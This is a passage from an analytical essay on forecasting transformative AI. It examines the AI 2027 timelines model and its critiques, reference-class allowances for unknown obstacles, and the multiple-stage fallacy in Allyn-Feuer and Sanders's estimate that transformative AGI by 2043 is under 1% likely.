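An early critic objected that this way of forecasting had a poor record, because people have weak intuitions about what a task requires and find new gaps after closing the old ones. The critic also noted that the list left out the ability to come up with new ideas. Lifland replied that coding doesn't seem to need much of this ability, and that with earlier benchmarks it had usually been clearer that a high score would be nowhere near enough. He accepted chess as a cautionary example, since people had once thought it would require general intelligence.

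The clearest weakness so far is one the forecasters had listed. METR and OpenAI have since found that AI does much worse on open-ended research and ordinary company tasks than on problems a program can grade, which is the gap in the third row. Three or six months may prove far too little time to close it, but that would be an error about a known gap. The objection about new gaps can be properly tested only when AI has crossed all the listed ones, because if it is still not a superhuman coder then, the list was missing something.

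In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a much longer critique, which concentrated on the model's structure. Lifland and Jurkovic had given a probability of 40% to 45% to a version of the time-horizon trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings then take:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

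The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Someone who changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds still got a high chance of a superhuman coder within a few years.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and Kokotajlo reply that someone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because they think doublings get easier as the AI becomes more capable. They also defend the infinite horizon. METR measures a task by how long people take, so if an AI is better than people at tasks of every length, no task is too long for it. This is a reasonable argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential if such an AI is possible, but it doesn't show that the change will happen at horizons of hours or weeks. Lifland's intuition is that the change becomes substantial somewhere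 between weeks and months, and he calls this weak evidence.

Titotal also showed that the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores never entered the simulation, which used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. Even if the simulation had used the curve, the result would have depended on where the forecasters assumed scores would level off. They assumed around 2.0, but with 1.4 the curve would never have reached the target of 1.5. Titotal's main complaint about the gap estimates was that they are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can check them against data.

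One problem titotal found was a bug in the code that made AI speed up research too early. Halfway to a superhuman coder, algorithmic progress was 3.06 times as fast as without AI, instead of the 1.87 times Lifland intended. Correcting titotal's points alone moved the simpler model's median by nine months. According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, all the corrections and improvements together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and reduced the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The group paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

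Titotal concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little support. Lifland and Kokotajlo answer that people have to guess about AI timelines anyway, since anyone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on how soon AI will change the profession. They argue that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". The corrections partly support them, because Johnson and titotal could find the errors only because the model's parts were written down. Nobody could have found an error in Lifland's unknown row this way, since it has no reasoning to check.

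### Sizing the unknown from past overruns

Planners of ordinary projects have the same difficulty, and some deal with it by checking how long similar projects took, which doesn't require them to imagine what will go wrong. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even when one knows that similar projects ran late. Kahneman's example was a team he belonged to that was writing a school textbook on decision-making. The members expected to need between 18 and 30 months, but the book took eight years. After they gave their estimates, Kahneman asked a colleague how other such teams had done, and the colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.

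The team had estimated the work by imagining the remaining steps, so their estimate left out any steps they hadn't thought of. In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster finds out how far similar past projects exceeded their estimates and adds a matching allowance to the new estimate. This helps account for unforeseen steps because the time a finished project took includes the steps nobody foresaw.

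Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned this into a procedure that the British government adopted for transport. The 2004 guidance he helped write gives the percentage planners should add to a budget, depending on how much risk of overspending they accept.

| Type of project | Addition for a 50% risk of overspending | Addition for a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 45% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 83% |
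| Rail | 40% | 68% |

Lifland's 5.5 months for unknown gaps add 15% to the 37 months for the gaps he could name, the same as the middle allowance for a road. Jurkovic's 3 months and FutureSearch's 14.7 months add 10% and 25% to their own totals. Lifland's upper figure of 30 months adds 81%, about what the guidance recommends for a cautious tunnel budget. The comparison is rough because the British figures are for costs and also cover known items that turn out more expensive than planned, whereas the AI forecasters gave each known gap its own range. Still, a middle allowance of 10% or 15% looks small for a superhuman coder, since nobody has built one and engineers have built thousands of roads.

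It is much harder to say which class a superhuman coder belongs to. Computer projects seem a closer match than roads. Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier studied 1,471 computer projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%, but one in six overran by 200% on average. This supports Lifland's choice of a curve with a long tail. But most of those projects were versions of systems that someone had built before. Davidson's list of ambitious technologies is a closer match in this respect, but it leaves out the projects that failed.

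The planning fallacy is best established for people's estimates of their own work, whereas Lifland and Jurkovic were forecasting other people's. Past forecasts about AI are another possible reference class, but their errors run in both directions. Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low, which would suggest subtracting months, while promises about driverless cars were too optimistic by years. The gaps in Lifland and Jurkovic's table lie between doing well on a test and doing a job without supervision. Driverless cars faced the same kind of gap, which is a reason to add time. But developers can reproduce most of a coding system's mistakes the same day, so it would be wrong to assume the same delay as for cars.

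### Grading the scenario

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) provides a small reference class by comparing the group's own scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025. It finds that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted speed, so a step that takes a year in the scenario would take about 18 months. In the scenario, AI advances from full coding automation to superintelligence in 2027. At the slower speed, that advance would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

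The 65% is an average over very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a prediction of $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the speed of a typical simulation that matched the scenario, or at 0.66 times the speed of the curve on a graph the group had published by mistake. The 65% also depends on averaging by category. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, because seven of the 15 were about computing power.

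The forecast's worst grade was for how much AI speeds up research. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project explains that it had initially overestimated this speed-up. Its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025, so the grade doesn't reflect real progress during the year.

By August 2026 the group put the overall pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. Stretching the scenario's dates to match is a useful correction for trends that run slower than expected. But these grades contain no information about the row for unknown gaps, because an obstacle that appears only after AI has crossed the listed gaps can't have slowed it down yet.

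### What happened to the unknown row

At the end of 2025 the group replaced the benchmarks-and-gaps model with the AI Futures Model, which forecast a slightly lower milestone called the "automated coder". AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The new model had no list of gaps. It estimated the time horizon an automated coder would need and calculated when AI would reach it.

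A forecast can also allow for gaps by raising the required horizon. In the simpler model of April 2025, Lifland thought a superhuman coder must handle real tasks of about six months, but he set the requirement on METR's scale at ten years, partly because METR's tasks leave out difficulties of real work and partly because the people METR timed were not the best in their field. Going from six months to ten years takes 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months at his doubling time of 4.5 months. In the table, his gaps other than task length and cost add up to 17.6 months, so the two allowances are nearly the same size. But nobody can tell how much of the ten years is for obstacles he couldn't name.

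Forecasts made with the new model moved both later and earlier. Between the end of 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. One reason was the switch to METR's enlarged task set.

In August 2026 AI Futures Project added two other ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive, because nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. This method accounts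 for any obstacle that already slows engineers down, even one nobody has identified, because the obstacle lowers the measured uplift, but it can't account for an obstacle that matters only when AI has to do the last parts of the job without people.

The newer model did not restore the row for unknown gaps, but two of the three forecasters adjusted its results to allow for unknowns. Lifland again moved his dates later in case the model had unnoticed limitations or mistakes, but by less than in 2025 because the group had tested this model more thoroughly. Brendan Halstead, who had joined the other two, thought the model's probabilities of an automated coder were too high. He lowered them from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035, partly because of unknown unknowns.

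Kokotajlo made no such allowance. He moved the model's date only a month earlier, and became slightly more confident because all three methods had given him almost the same answer. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks because he chose the inputs for all three, though he says he did so without calculating the results. All three also extend a recent trend, so an obstacle that broke the trend in AI's abilities could make all of them wrong.

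Halstead also explicitly allowed for unknown delays at a later stage, between the automated coder and an AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task. In a quarter of his simulations, that stage has to last at least six months, to account for research steps that can't be done in parallel and that the model leaves out. As an example, he noted that until recently the group had forgotten that developers need time to retrain a model before they can benefit from a new algorithm.

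## Multiplying the probabilities of ten obstacles

The AI 2027 forecasters estimated a date by adding up the months each gap might take. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) instead fixed the date at 2043. They listed ten events that would all have to happen by then, estimated the probability of each, and multiplied these probabilities to get 0.4%.

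Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, which set a demanding standard for transformative AGI. The system had to perform nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones such as teaching children to swim, at human cost or less. They put that cost at $25 an hour. A superhuman system that cost more would not count, nor would a cheap one with large gaps in its abilities.

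Each estimate in the table assumes that the events in the rows above it have happened. The last column shows the figures with every chance of failure halved.

| Required by 2043 | Estimate | With half the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms that can learn nearly any human task | 60% | 80% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% | 70% |
| Running costs below $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 58% |
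| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 80% |
| Massive growth in the production of chips and power | 46% | 73% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 85% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 85% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 97.5% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 12% |

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, one author explained several of the paper's figures. He thought suitable algorithms were likely but not certain, because twenty years is a short time, easier problems have taken longer, and AI researchers have often been overconfident. He called estimates above 60% "completely reasonable". The 40% for fast learning is based on the contrast between games, which a computer can simulate and score, and driving, which takes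 supervised practice on real roads. If the algorithms came late, there would also be little time for training before 2043.

The 16% is the lowest estimate because the authors thought efficiency would have to improve at least 100,000-fold, relative to the computers of 2023, the human brain or some combination. Robots are on the list because so much work is physical, and the fifth row because chip factories and power stations take years to build. A war could also affect the supply of chips, since Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced ones.

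The product is very sensitive to these estimates. Adding five percentage points to each one more than doubles the product, to 1.0%, and subtracting five lowers it to 0.13%. Yet hardly anyone can tell whether the probability of cheap robots by 2043 is 60% or 65%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that a result above 10% would require probabilities that feel unreasonably high. But the estimates in the last column multiply to 12%, and seven of the ten are 85% or lower.

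### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky had already called the error in such calculations the multiple-stage fallacy. In a passage that *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes and disputes, he says people make three mistakes. When they estimate a later stage, they don't really assume that the earlier ones succeeded. They overlook other ways of reaching a stage. They also prefer middling probabilities to extreme ones, so a long enough list can make almost anything look improbable.

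His example is a forecast by Nate Silver, the founder of the website FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. With a 50% chance at each stage, Trump's chance of surviving all six was 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

A simple model shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose there was a one-in-three chance in 2015 that Trump was a strong candidate, who would survive each stage with a probability of 90%, and a two-in-three chance that he was a weak one, who would survive each with a probability of 30%. His chance of surviving the first stage was then 50%, as Silver said. But survival would itself have been evidence of strength, so the chance for the second stage would have been 66%, and for the sixth almost 90%. The chance of surviving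 all six was:

1/3 × 0.9⁶ + 2/3 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 18%

That is eleven times Silver's figure, with the same estimate for the first stage.

Silver's third stage was the early voting in Iowa and New Hampshire. In mid-February 2016, with three stages left, his figures would have given Trump a 12.5% chance of the nomination. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* describes the nomination as near-inevitable by the start of that month, though with hindsight. Yudkowsky adds that remembering to condition on earlier successes isn't enough, because people revise their views less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one.

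One famous miss doesn't show how often the method fails. Yudkowsky's other example is Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that doctors will one day revive people frozen after death. Kaufman replies that his figures were conditional and that he knew of no second route likely enough to matter. He also points out that businesses routinely multiply the probabilities of successive stages to predict how many potential customers will buy, and that this works better than guessing the total. But a business can get its conditional probabilities by counting how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next. Nobody has such counts for AGI, so forecasters have to imagine each condition.

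### Are the ten figures conditional?

The authors give the same defence as Kaufman. In the forum discussion, one of them says that their unconditional estimates for some events are far lower, because they expect progress towards AGI to speed up the later steps. Multiplying conditional probabilities is also simply correct. For three events, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

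A commenter on *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue on LessWrong, jokes about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that equations multiplying the probabilities of many stages are false. If ten events are all necessary and each has the stated conditional probability, the conclusion follows, even if the long list looks suspicious.

It is harder to say whether 46% is high enough for the fifth row. That row assumes that AI can learn nearly any job, runs for less than $25 an hour and has robots to work with. Investors would then have an enormous incentive to build chip factories and power stations, which suggests a higher figure. In a reply to another reader of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, its authors argued that if training the first AGI takes at least 3 × 10³⁰ operations, about ten million times what GPT-3 took, that AGI can't help to build the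 computers it is trained on. Less capable systems could help, but the authors didn't expect them to transform construction. This is a good reply if AGI needs that much computation, but if it needs far less, AGI could arrive early and spend years speeding up the rest of the construction.

The forum's longest critique focuses on the second mistake, overlooked alternatives. Its writer compares the estimate to finding the chance that the sum of five bell-curve quantities will be above average. The right answer is 1/2, but requiring all five to be above average gives 1/32. Running costs are similar, because an unusually efficient algorithm can make up for expensive chips. The critic later acknowledged that the third row allows for algorithms much better than the brain's.

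The same efficiency would make the fifth row easier to satisfy. If AI did the work of a billion people and needed one kilowatt for each, it would use a terawatt, nearly 30% of the electricity the world now generates on average. If better algorithms cut the requirement to a tenth, that share would fall to about 3%. A world that meets the cost target easily will therefore need much less growth in chips and power, and the conditional estimate has to include that possibility.

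One of the authors also mentions that an AI might not need to learn every task quickly. It could first practise AI research on a massive scale, then use the results to become good at many other things, including teaching swimming without any child drowning. If this is possible, the second row partly describes one way to succeed.

The third mistake could affect the result even if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoided the first two. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives the example of a claim whose correct probability is 90%. If someone splits it into two dozen parts and assigns each a confident-sounding 95%, the product is 29%. Each part would need a probability of about 99.6% for the product to be 90%, and few people would choose a number that high. The effect is smaller with only ten rows, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did use 90% and 95% for some of them.

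Long lists can also exaggerate a probability, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* argues about lists of alternative routes, any one of which would be enough. Ten independent routes to AGI with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If the true figure for each is 3%, the total is 26%. An optimist who keeps adding routes can therefore overstate the chance of AGI, just as a sceptic who keeps adding obstacles can understate it.

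### What lists do to people's estimates

Psychologists have found errors in both directions. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on coloured marbles. One bet paid if they drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another paid if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning is 0.9⁷, or 48%, compared with 50% for the first. They seem to have started from the 90% and not lowered it enough.

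Forecasters who think of AGI as a series of steps that will each probably succeed can overestimate the chance that all of them will. Ten independent steps with a 90% chance each have only about a 35% chance of all succeeding. Writing down the steps and multiplying their probabilities corrects this error, which is the best psychological argument for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's method.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described the opposite problem in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge an event's probability by the evidence its description brings to mind, so the event seems more probable when its parts are spelled out. When they asked students what share of deaths in the United States resulted from natural causes, the average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average answers added up to 73%. Listing ways AGI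 could be delayed should likewise make delay seem more probable than asking a single question about it would.

People also tend to underestimate causes that a list leaves out, and this effect matters more for unknown obstacles. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, with a branch for all other problems. People put about 8% of failures in that branch. Another group saw a diagram that left out several major causes, such as ignition faults. They should have put 47% of failures in the last branch but put only 14% there. Experienced mechanics also failed to notice most of what was missing.

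Forecasters who list obstacles are therefore likely to overestimate the listed ones and underestimate the rest. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have no separate row for unknown obstacles, although their broader rows partly allow for them. An eleventh requirement with an 80% chance of success would lower their result from 0.4% to 0.32%. An incomplete list makes the product too high, while cautious estimates for the listed items make it too low, and the two errors may not cancel.

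A forecaster who adds a row for "other" still has to decide how large to make it. Kaufman's first estimate for frozen bodies included so many categories of "other" that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he later considered a mistake. Lifland's row for unknown gaps hardly moved his central estimate, so if it was wrong, it was too small.

### The list in late 2026

More than three years after the paper, its 16% estimate for running costs looks too low. In December 2024, o3's high score on ARC-AGI-1 cost about $4,560 per puzzle. A year later, ARC Prize verified a slightly higher score, 90.5%, by GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 per puzzle, a reduction of 99.7%. That comparison overstates the trend, because o3 had come within 12 points of its high score for only $26 per puzzle. But Epoch AI's broader estimate, that the computation needed to train a system of a given ability falls by two-thirds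 each year, also suggests fast progress. If running costs fell as quickly, a 100,000-fold reduction would take ten and a half years.

The newest abilities still cost far more than $25 an hour. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the third ARC test cost $342 per game. At that rate, matching an hour of human play would cost nearly $2,600, about a hundred times the limit. Prices could fall that far well before 2043, but the limit applies to nearly all valuable work, including tasks that no system can yet do at any price.

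The 60% for algorithms also looks low, though nobody can refute it yet. Time horizons on METR's tests have grown faster than the original trend. The evidence on fast learning, which the second row requires, is mixed. Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people did, but driverless cars still meet situations on real roads that years of simulation didn't prepare them for. One author was already "pretty open to updating higher" on this row in 2023.

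Physical work has shown no progress like that in software. Brooks's pessimistic predictions about delivery and care robots still held in mid-2026. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, nearly the same number as the year before, and most of those repeat a fixed set of movements. But 17 years remain, and better AI could make robots much more useful, so the 60% estimate for robots should fall only slightly, if at all.

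Chip production is harder to judge. Nvidia's data-centre sales grew from $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to $115 billion in the year to January 2025, and have continued to rise. The number of chips grew less than sales did, since prices also rose, but computing power grew more, since each new generation of chips does more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected rapid growth on any path to AGI, so a few years of it doesn't contradict their 46% estimate. How much more growth AGI would require depends on its efficiency, which nobody knows.

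The last five rows remain almost untested. If a 30% risk of a derailing war were spread evenly over twenty years, the chance of getting through the first three and a half without one would be 94%. The absence of such a war so far therefore favours a forecaster who saw no risk by a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. The risks from war and regulation may also grow as AI becomes more important to governments.

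Suppose the evidence justifies raising the estimate for algorithms to 85%, for fast learning to 60% and for running costs to 50%. The product rises from 0.4% to 2.7%. If all three were certain, it would be 10%, which is the product of the other seven estimates. Someone who gives transformative AGI by 2043 a 50% probability must therefore think either that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were also much too pessimistic about robots, chips or disasters, or that success in software would make the remaining obstacles far easier to overcome than they assumed in their conditional estimates.
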